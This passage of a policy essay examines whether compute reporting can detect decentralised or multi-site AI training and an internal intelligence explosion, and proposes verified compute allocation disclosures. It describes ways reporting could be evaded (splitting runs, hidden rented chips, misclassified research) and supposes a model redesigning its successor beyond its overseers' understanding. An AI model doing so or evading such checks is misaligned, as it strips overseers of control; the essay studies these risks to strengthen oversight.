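The list would also have to cover more than the largest clusters. Training works best when chips are close together and have fast connections, which is why BIS's draft rule covered only well-connected clusters above 10^20 operations per second. Inference doesn't need either, so a company could spread the 200,000 chips over ten sites, each with a rated speed of 2 × 10^19, and run just as many copies without any site reaching the threshold. Officials would need a company's total computing power across all sites, including rented chips, to know how much AI work it can do.

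## Can governments still see training that is spread over many sites?

Chips training one model have to exchange results constantly. For years this kept large runs inside single data centres, which outsiders can find from satellite pictures and power records. Newer methods need far less communication, so a company can now train one model in several data centres, and strangers can train one together over the ordinary internet.

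### Why training needs fast links

In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains on a different share of the text. At every step, each group calculates how it would adjust each parameter. The groups average these proposed adjustments, called gradients, and all make the same change before the next step. A gradient has one number for every parameter, so each exchange is about as large as the model.

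Servers in a data centre can exchange tens of gigabytes per second, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, thousands of times less. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what that would mean for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, with each number stored in 32 bits and every exchange involving one upload and one download:

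2 × (6.71 × 10^11) × 32 / (6 × 10^7) ≈ 7 × 10^5 seconds, or about 8 days

V3's training took roughly 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would last about 5,000 years.

The way round this is to exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, H, without contacting the others. It then sends only the total change:

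average change = mean over all sites of (parameters before − parameters after H steps)

The system uses this average to update the shared model, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds, and every site starts the next round from the updated model. With H = 500, the 5,000 years fall to about ten.

Later methods reduce communication further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues. Other methods send only the largest changes, rounded, and save the rest for later. Covenant-72B was trained over the internet with 30 local steps between exchanges and 146-fold compression, which together cut communication about 4,400-fold. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that participants' chips spent about 94.5% of their time computing.

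*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes Google's latest version, in which sites no longer wait for one another. A central program merges updates from whichever sites have sent them, and a site that breaks down catches up later. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, 80% of the cluster's time was productive when the chips were divided into eight independent groups, compared with 40% for a single group. Google therefore has a reason to use the method even when bandwidth is plentiful.

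These methods make training less efficient because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. In the experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites suggests that a run would need six times as much compute for the same result. A compute report would therefore make a model trained this way look more capable than it is.

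### One developer, several buildings

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two situations that policy debates often confuse. In multi-site training, which the paper calls distributed training, one developer coordinates data centres in different places. In decentralised training, many parties contribute hardware and there may be no central coordinator.

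Multi-site training is already normal at the largest companies. Kryś and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, and Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States with Decoupled DiLoCo. The developer is publicly known in each case. A notice under the EU's AI Act would look the same as one for single-site training, since it gives total compute and no location.

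Checking the notice is harder, though. If four sites like the 250-megawatt one in the earlier example shared a run of 10^26 FLOP, each would be busy for three or four days, and nothing about any one site would connect it to the other three. The regulator needs a list of all the sites involved, which the developer can easily supply.

The individual sites are still very large. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The smallest site would draw 300 megawatts and, by Epoch AI's figures, perform about 6 × 10^20 FLOP per second. That is several times the level at which BIS's draft rule would have required a company to declare a cluster, so the company would have had to declare every site in this plan.

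That plan's network of 4,800 km of optical fibre would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses where they can get the power. A network with more links has more points that can fail and needs more complicated software. Companies that build in many places must also deal with many permitting authorities and find skilled workers for each site. A scattered network also can't run every training method that a single campus can, including future ones that need constant communication.

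Limits on electricity supply, however, favor spreading training over several sites. Five gigawatts is difficult to supply in one place, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out, and utilities often prefer to sign several smaller contracts. Epoch AI thinks companies will turn to multi-site clusters mainly for projects above ten gigawatts, with individual sites of hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts. Training runs will therefore probably use more sites, but governments should have little trouble finding sites this large.

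### Many owners, perhaps no developer

Covenant-72B is an example of decentralised training. At least 70 participants contributed in total, with about 17 in an average round, and each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Participants did not need approval to join. Software scored each contribution, selected which ones to use and rewarded contributors through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The model scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, similarly judged that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now.

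Pluralis-8B, the model that Avraham and colleagues describe, went further. Most of its 330 contributing machines used consumer graphics chips, and each held only a slice of the model, so no participant ever had all the parameters. BIS wanted to ask who owned a model's parameters, which for a model like this could be several hundred people or nobody.

An official could still have found someone to ask about each of these runs. Covenant AI organised the first and published the model. Pluralis, the company behind the second, ran the service that admitted new machines. Pluralis also monitored the run and saved copies of the model during training. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no project had yet become fully decentralised, although that is the goal of some. While that remains true, a law can place the reporting duty on whoever admits participants or coordinates their work.

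If a training run has no organiser, a reporting duty on individual participants would achieve very little. The average contributor to Pluralis-8B supplied about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, which is below any sensible reporting threshold. A single A100 chip could perform that much computation in three days at full speed.

It can even be unclear what counts as a run. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I* came out of a 70-day competition in 2026 in which independent participants repeatedly trained challengers from the current best version. A challenger replaced that version if it predicted text measurably better, which happened 203 times. Regulators could treat this as one run or as hundreds of small ones by different developers. For reporting, they would do better to add up all the compute behind the final model, as the EU's guidelines do for a single provider.

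### How far behind are the decentralised runs?

The compute figures for the best-known models trained over the internet come from the rule of thumb given at the start. The last row shows Epoch AI's estimate for a model trained in the ordinary way, for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.6% |
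| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 3% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 5% |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.007% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 50 times |

Orion-100B has the most parameters of the models trained over the internet but used the least compute. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls the run a demonstration of the system, and the company Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days to save money. It used 48 rented chips in five American data centres, so it was closer to multi-site training than to a volunteer project.

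Covenant-72B used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, and the gap between it and the largest runs is probably wider today. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, they now use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

The compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's count, which is faster than for frontier runs. At that rate, a decentralised run would pass the EU threshold around spring 2027 and 10^26 FLOP around the end of that year. But the models announced since Covenant-72B have used less compute or had fewer parameters, so the trend may already be slowing. Even if both growth rates had continued from December 2025, decentralised runs would have needed about five and a half years to catch up with the frontier.

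Epoch AI thinks that getting enough people to contribute chips will be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth, and it uses two earlier projects to estimate how many might. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. A training network that fast could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network, which pays its participants, contains about $30 billion of equipment. Its machines can't train AI models, but the same money spent on AI chips would support a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. By comparison, Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the main decentralised-training startups had raised about $145 million between them.

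Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. They could easily pass the EU's threshold, but that matters more for misuse than for spotting a takeoff.

### What reporting would need to cover

A developer might also split a run across sites on purpose to avoid notice. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that this is technically feasible but costs more, and that governments can restore monitoring with suitable countermeasures. A duty on developers to declare their runs would therefore need to be backed by records that others keep.

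One such record is the register of computing clusters in an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works. Owners would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, and officials would monitor those clusters. According to Rahman's summary, the agreement would ban pretraining above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23, and would allow training between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. Under these limits, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B could have been trained legally under supervision, but training DeepSeek's V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal.

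Sixteen chips sounds absurdly low next to BIS's draft rule, which would have applied to clusters of about 100,000 H100s. It makes more sense next to the ban. At 40% of its rated speed, a cluster of 16 would take this long to reach 10^24 FLOP:

10^24 / (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

A single unregistered cluster thus could not break the ban in any useful time. But universities and small companies would have to register equipment that fits in a couple of servers. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, so there could in principle be close to a million entries, though one entry can cover a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips. This burden is reasonable if governments have agreed to halt large training runs and need to verify the halt, but it is far too heavy for a country that only wants to know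 what its largest developers are doing.

A register of individual chips, which several writers discussed earlier support, doesn't depend on how owners group them. Sellers would record the first buyer, and owners would report resales and moves. Officials could then compare the number of chips a company bought with the number in its declared clusters. The register would not show what the chips were used for, and it would miss projects like Pluralis-8B unless it included the consumer graphics cards in people's gaming computers.

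Chips that measure their own use could fill part of this gap, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough are in use. Until then, the companies that rent out chips are the best source of information about how those chips are used.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares cloud providers to banks, which must verify their customers' identities and keep records to prevent money laundering. Cloud providers already keep billing records and basic technical data, which are probably enough to estimate how much compute a customer has used and whether the work was training or inference, without reading the customer's code or data. Biden's 2023 executive order called for providers to identify foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable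 models. The paper proposes extending this to American customers working at the frontier. It also proposes covering AI companies that run their own data centres, because otherwise the largest developers would escape the checks.

Software can recognise AI training fairly well when customers cooperate. Ansari cites software that did so with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network activity. But suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, 20 of which are training models, and the software is wrong 5% of the time for both groups. It would flag 19 of the 20 and also 49 customers doing something else. A flag would therefore justify questioning a customer but would be weak grounds for an accusation. Nobody has systematically tested how the software performs when customers try to disguise their activity.

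A provider also sees only the computing that customers rent from it. A company that rents from three providers for ordinary commercial reasons might use 4 × 10^24 FLOP at each, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25. The total is above the EU threshold, but none of the three providers would see a run that large. To detect it, one agency would have to receive all three records and recognise the same customer in each, which requires a foreign government's help if a provider is abroad.

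Records can also fail to show that several sites are working on one model, but the engineers who run the job know. Rahman recommends whistleblowing as one countermeasure. For this to work, employees need a confidential channel to the government, legal protection from being fired for using it, and a rule that the company has broken. California law doesn't currently require companies to declare training runs, so an engineer there who learned of an undeclared run would have no violation to report.

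### Can anyone govern general-purpose computing?

Some sceptics think this is futile. Computers are general-purpose machines, hundreds of millions of people own them, and the methods for joining them together are public. The sceptics conclude that a government would have to watch everyone's computer to know about all AI training, and that it should not try. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues more narrowly that no core technical obstacle prevents decentralised training. The company has a commercial interest in this being true, but its own model is decent evidence for it.

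Kryś and colleagues reply that low-communication methods change how developers can use compute but do not reduce the amount they need. Large companies can also adopt any improvement that volunteers discover and apply it to many more chips. They therefore expect the largest companies to keep their lead and expect compute to remain relevant to policy for the foreseeable future.

A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 19,000 times as much compute as Pluralis-8B. If each machine contributed as much as those used for Pluralis-8B did, the project would need over six million machines, before allowing for the losses that come with more participants. It would be very hard to recruit that many participants without officials hearing about it.

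The sceptics' case is much stronger for smaller models. By the same arithmetic, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 13,000 machines and one of 10^25 about 130,000, both fewer than the 280,000 graphics chips that Folding@home had at its peak. Some projects of this size might have no organiser a government could question or order to stop. Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in such projects, which could keep a few companies from controlling AI and let people contribute private data without handing it over. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in time.

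## What would training-run reports show if takeoff happened inside one company?

If takeoff happened inside one company, that company would be using AI to improve AI on chips it already had. It would need no outside contributors, unlike a volunteer project, and perhaps no new data centre.

### A takeoff on the same chips

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes how takeoff could happen inside one company. AI systems take over the work of AI researchers, find better methods, and help build stronger systems that find still better methods, all without more hardware. Software here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the tools that models use. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains why takeoff could happen quickly. A company can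 put a better model to work almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

Suppose a company owns the 250-megawatt site from the earlier examples, and a law like BIS's draft rule makes it declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP. It trains Model A with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes about two months on half the site's chips.

| Step | Inside the company | What the declarations show |
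|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company trains Model A | The company's name and a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2 | It keeps A private and runs copies of it as researchers on the other half of the chips | Nothing, because running a model is not training |
| 3 | The copies test new methods in many small experiments | Nothing, because each experiment is far below the threshold |
| 4 | The new methods are 30 times as efficient, and the company trains Model B in a third of the time, with 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP | Nothing, because the run is below the threshold |
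| 5 | B takes over the research and the company repeats the process | Nothing, or a run no larger than A's |

With the old methods, a model as strong as B would have taken 2 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as A. The split in step 4 is Eth and Davidson's example, in which a 30-fold gain makes the run three times shorter and leaves a factor of ten for a stronger model. If the company instead trained B for the full two months, it would declare 2 × 10^26 FLOP a second time. The regulator might conclude that the company had trained much the same model again, and satellite pictures would not help it tell the difference.

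The research staff in step 2 could be enormous. Chan and colleagues take 500,000 tokens as the equivalent of one researcher's working day. On the assumptions used earlier for this site, half its chips could generate about 4.3 × 10^12 tokens a day:

(4.3 × 10^12) / (5 × 10^5) ≈ 8.6 million researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI as a whole could run between 2 million and 200 million copies of a model, assuming it is as good as an expert and costs no more to run than today's models. Many of the copies would duplicate one another's work, but the leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

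Even now, reports of large training runs would leave out most of the compute used in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Would the company need more chips?

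How little the regulator learns depends on whether the company's AI research needs ever more computing power. If it does, the company has to buy chips and find electricity for them, and both leave records. Otherwise, the company can make a lot of progress without doing anything that compute reports would show.

Progress could fade even with plenty of chips, because ideas get harder to find. Researchers describe this with r, roughly the number of times software quality doubles each time total research effort doubles. Once AI systems do all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

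Chan and colleagues use estimates from three areas of AI research, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. On the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress would be a little over ten times as fast as at the start. Nine doublings multiply efficiency by 512, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would match a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP using the original methods. Epoch AI sketched a network of 23 data centres for a run of that size.

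This calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. For two of the three research areas, the 90% range for r includes values below 1, at which there would be no acceleration. The starting doubling time of 4.5 months implies a sixfold gain in efficiency each year. At the threefold rate used earlier for thresholds, the same nine doublings would take about 29 months. The model also excludes, by design, any shortage of computing power.

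Sceptics think the shortage of compute would be decisive. Researchers mostly find out what works by running experiments, which take compute. Once the AI researchers have made the best use of the available chips, adding more researchers achieves little.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out a version of this argument that Epoch AI had made with a standard economic formula:

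pace of progress = (0.5 × compute^ρ + 0.5 × research labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how well labour can replace compute. If it is negative, neither can fully replace the other, and unlimited labour on a fixed stock of chips speeds progress up by at most:

maximum speed-up = 2^(−1/ρ)

Epoch AI used a figure for US manufacturing, equivalent to ρ = −0.4, which caps the speed-up at about sixfold. At ρ = −1 the cap is twofold, and at ρ = −0.2 it is 32-fold. Whether a takeoff on fixed hardware is possible therefore depends on modest differences in ρ, which nobody has measured well for AI research.

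Forethought doubts that evidence from factories is much of a guide to AI research. Economists have usually studied cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed by about a factor of two, while the AI research workforce could grow a thousandfold or more. The workers would also become smarter and faster, which the factory estimates don't cover. And with better methods, experiments need less compute, so a company could run more of them on the same chips.

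That last reply leads to the real disagreement. Suppose the company can spend 10^27 FLOP a year on experiments, and an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much compute as a main training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Then it can run:

10^27 / (2 × 10^24) = 500 experiments a year

Better methods don't change the number of experiments researchers can run each year, because they improve the large model as much as the small ones, and a useful test still takes 1% of the main run's compute. But if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, methods ten times as efficient allow 5,000 experiments a year instead of 500.

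*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tested whether compute and research labour can substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It found that they can in its basic model, but found the opposite after accounting for the growing size of the leading AI models.

Some evidence suggests that small experiments are enough. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. Forethought also points out that progress has not slowed even though companies can run fewer experiments near the size of the largest models than they could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Eth and Davidson admit that this pattern might not hold on fixed hardware, since researchers may have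 been collecting the easy discoveries that became possible at each new scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important advances help larger models more, which gives the sceptics some support.

With hardware held constant, Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 0.5 to 2, which leaves the question open. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that, within a year, better software alone could do the work of 100,000 times more training compute. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. These are judgements by people who have long studied the problem, not measurements. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026),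 a newer economic model, leaves the compute bottleneck to future research.

Long training runs could also slow a takeoff, since some take three months or more. A company can avoid part of this delay by improving an existing model or, as in step 4, by making its runs shorter. Both would reduce the compute it had to report.

### How much of the research is already automatic?

AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. In August 2026, they completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues, who report these figures, also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 could not complete some debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

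The Institute for Progress describes a test of research judgement on an open problem in AI safety. Over five to seven days, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The Institute also cites a simple forecast by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

It is much less clear how much this work speeds up progress. In a METR survey, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported about 4 times for its own staff. People are not very good at judging their own productivity, and writing code faster doesn't help much if the slow part is waiting for an experiment. The test results described earlier don't settle the question either, since Anthropic's showed a steeper trend and Epoch AI's did not.

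A calculation from September comes down between the two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* multiplies three quantities: how much research effort improves methods, how much better methods improve a model, and how much a better model adds to research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. With rough values for the first two, the condition is:

1 × 6.5 × gain in research productivity > 1

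So each one-point improvement on Epoch AI's index of model ability would have to make research at least 15% more productive. The paper estimates about 9%, which gives a product of roughly 0.6. AI is helping to improve AI, but not yet enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. The paper also finds signs that the effect is getting stronger. Cotra and Denain later found that OpenAI's log-perplexity had begun to fall seven times as fast, which is consistent with a strengthening effect, although more training compute could explain some of the change.

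Better numbers may not settle whether AI will progress rapidly or plateau. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who expected rapid progress and those who expected a plateau could each explain away evidence for the other view.

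If AI could do 90% of AI research instantly, a sceptic would say that people still have to do the other 10%, so progress can be at most ten times as fast. Someone who expects an explosion would answer that AI will soon do that part too. Toner and colleagues conclude that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Events since the workshop support this conclusion, because automation has advanced a great deal and the disagreement remains.

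Training-run reports are particularly weak evidence in this argument. If a company declared no larger run for six quarters, one official could take this as a sign that progress had stalled, while another could suspect that the company no longer needed larger runs. Toner and colleagues still want governments to collect more information, and name more direct indicators of automation, such as the size of the tasks that companies delegate to AI.

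### What does the law say about models used only inside a company?

Lawyers call using an AI system inside the company that built it "internal deployment". In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, since automating the work of scarce researchers gives a company an advantage it may not want to sell. They reviewed more than 20 laws and proposals in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, a court could read "deploy" to include internal use, and a few explicitly cover it.

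*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) is less reassuring. On a plain reading, the EU's AI Act leaves out a model that never reaches the market, but Kwon and Casper think it can reach further. A recital, an explanatory note at the start of the law, treats a model as placed on the market once the provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and the Act counts a company's own use as service. No court has tested this reading. Toner and colleagues add that the Act may not cover internal use outside the EU, where most of the leading developers are. Even if it did, the provider would have to file detailed reports on a model's abilities only when it markets the model.

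Laws in California and New York cover internal use and require companies to send officials confidential risk summaries every quarter. Companies must also review the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. The officials receive the summaries without the underlying test results and cannot check them independently. Kwon and Casper compare the quarterly summaries to snapshots of a moving target. A company could assess a system in January and retrain it every day in February, with no single change large enough to count as material under its own criteria.

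New York also makes large developers register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew the registration every two years. Officials can use this to learn which companies to watch, but not what systems those companies run internally. Even a list of names matters. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model parameters, but officials would first have to know that the developer existed and was covered. They might have no reason to ask if the company never released its model.

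Declaring large training runs would solve that problem in the scenario above. The declaration for Model A's run would identify the company to officials before A had automated anything, and a law like the federal bill would then let them ask what A was doing.

### Two and a half years between reports

Suppose progress now runs ten times as fast as before. The amount that can happen between two reports, measured at the old pace, is:

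hidden progress = time between reports × 10

The last column of the table assumes that methods were becoming three times as efficient each year before the acceleration.

| Delay | Where it comes from | Progress at the old pace | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Proposed AI Incident Reporting Act | 10 weeks | 1.2-fold |
| 14 days | EU notification deadline | About 5 months | 1.5-fold |
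| 30 days | Time to answer BIS's questions under its draft rule | About 10 months | 2.5-fold |
| 90 days | Quarterly reporting | About 2.5 years | 15-fold |

A quarterly report could therefore be, in effect, two and a half years out of date. BIS's schedule would have added another two weeks after each quarter ended. The section on the next six months would be even less reliable, since it would cover as much change as a five-year plan does today.

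The company would have to report every nine days to keep officials as well informed as quarterly reports would at the old pace. A company could do this by having AI systems fill in the forms, but the agency's staff would also have to read the reports and decide what to do every nine days.

More frequent reports would not help much if they contained the same information. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress takes 17 months to become ten times as fast, long enough for five quarterly reports. Those reports would give officials some warning if one of the figures rose as research accelerated, but the compute used in the largest training run might not rise at all. Eth and Davidson therefore expect measures based on computing power to go out of date quickly for the leading developers. They recommend monitoring companies' research progress and testing their most capable internal models.

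### What officials could still use

Fixed hardware makes the run figures uninformative, but it also keeps a list of the hardware accurate. If a company told officials in January which data centres it used and how many chips each had, most of that would still be true in June, however much its models had improved.

Such a list would save time in an emergency. Suppose an employee told the government that a model was redesigning its successor and that the people in charge no longer understood the changes. Officials would need to quickly reach someone who could stop the work, because a week's delay would allow as much progress as ten weeks at the old pace. They would also need to know whether the company rented chips elsewhere, because stopping the work at one site would achieve little if copies of the model were running at others.

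Chan and colleagues want governments to agree on procedures with AI companies and data-centre operators in advance, including ways to pause particular research jobs without shutting down a whole site. Stix and colleagues likewise recommend that companies and governments prepare emergency plans together. Both proposals require knowing which companies and sites to include. A basic declaration of a training run identifies only the company, so it would also need to give the locations of the company's clusters, as Biden's executive order required, and a contact who could act at any hour.

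Officials could not tell from any of this when to act. They would have to depend on an employee, an incident report, or fuller reports about how the company was using its chips.

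## Would reports on how companies use their computing power show more?

A company could go through an AI takeoff without buying more chips or starting a training run large enough to declare, but its AI researchers would still need chips for their work. If the company moved half its chips from serving customers to research, a compute allocation disclosure, which reports how a company divides its computing power, would show the change.

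In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that leading AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland would like the results to be public but thinks the checking matters more.

The auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company says, and that the company has no other chips. Suppose a company reports 200,000 chips, with 40,000 of them (20%) used for AI research. If it has secretly rented another 50,000 and uses them all for research, the true share is 36% (90,000 of 250,000), even though its report on the visible chips was accurate.

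Auditors can look for hidden chips by comparing a developer's own logs with bills from the companies that rent it hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

### Why plans to slow AI depend on these checks

Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI, short of switching off the chips, needs this kind of verification. Some plans limit the inputs to AI research, such as compute or access to the newest models. Others require safeguards and need a way to stop companies that lack them. In either case, a company can cheat by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

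If a rule made a company wait before using a new model in its own research, an auditor would have to check that no internal job ran the model during the wait. The auditor would also have to look for research done with the model through the company's public service, or with a rival's model. These checks would mean little unless the auditor had accounted for all the chips.

The argument is convincing about hidden chips but weaker about the categories. An auditor enforcing a ban on large training runs has to find large jobs but doesn't have to decide whether thousands of small ones count as safety research. Lifland anticipates this objection and replies that delaying training runs alone is a poor way to slow AI.

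If large runs stop while small experiments continue, researchers keep finding better methods that nobody has yet used at full scale. Lifland calls this stock of unused progress a software overhang. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a six-month halt leaves the company with methods that are 1.7 times as efficient. If AI systems are doing the research ten times as fast, the same six months contain five years of progress:

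3^5 ≈ 240-fold

Larsen and colleagues thought perplexity limits carried the same danger of a sudden jump in ability once the halt ends, or sooner if someone steals the methods. To prevent this, a government would also have to slow the small experiments, so it would need to know how much compute they use.

The sceptics in the previous section suspect that researchers can't find or confirm the most important advances without large runs. If they're right, the overhang could be smaller than this calculation suggests. A halt also gives people time to repair software and study existing models. But a delay to training runs achieves less as small-scale research gets faster.

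### From chip logs to a published figure

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could produce these figures. It would start by logging every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also record the code and data, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs it launched. For jobs that run a finished model, the log would record which model, how many tokens, and whether the answers later went into training. It would leave out the transcript for customers whose agreements bar the company from keeping the text of their requests.

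The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. The result depends on the conversion rate. Suppose a company serves customers on 100,000 H100s and does all its research on 40,000 newer chips. Research takes up 50% of its compute if each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, but 44% if each counts as two. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion rates.

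AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities work, which makes models more capable, and everything else. Work that improves both capabilities and safety would count as capabilities work. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle because chips were broken, held in reserve or not yet in use.

Capabilities research is hard to separate from other uses of compute. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss research that speeds up AI. They note that the simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does, but they want companies to be able to use their remaining compute for safety research and for customers.

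Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks, together with the method, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Each report would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capabilities work. An auditor would pick them at random, giving projects that use more compute a higher chance of selection. If 10% of the compute in that category were really going to capabilities work, the chance that at least one such project appeared among the 30 would be:

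1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

If only 2% were misclassified, the chance would be 45% in one report and higher over several. Readers would also need an honest enough description to recognise the mistake.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two imaginary disclosures from one company, before and after it shifts compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
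| Serving customers, where the answers later help train models | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking requests for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work, the sum of the first two rows, falls from 66% to 20%. At a company with 200,000 chips, the number used for capabilities work would drop from 132,000 to 40,000, while the number serving customers would more than double.

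The company's total compute would probably keep growing, though. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, the time before capabilities research has as many chips as it had before the cut is:

log(66 / 20) / log 4 ≈ 0.86 years, or about ten months

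If compute grows steadily, the cut therefore keeps the compute for capabilities research about ten months behind where it would otherwise be. For a 15% cap, the same calculation gives about 13 months. Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the blog version of the proposal, estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

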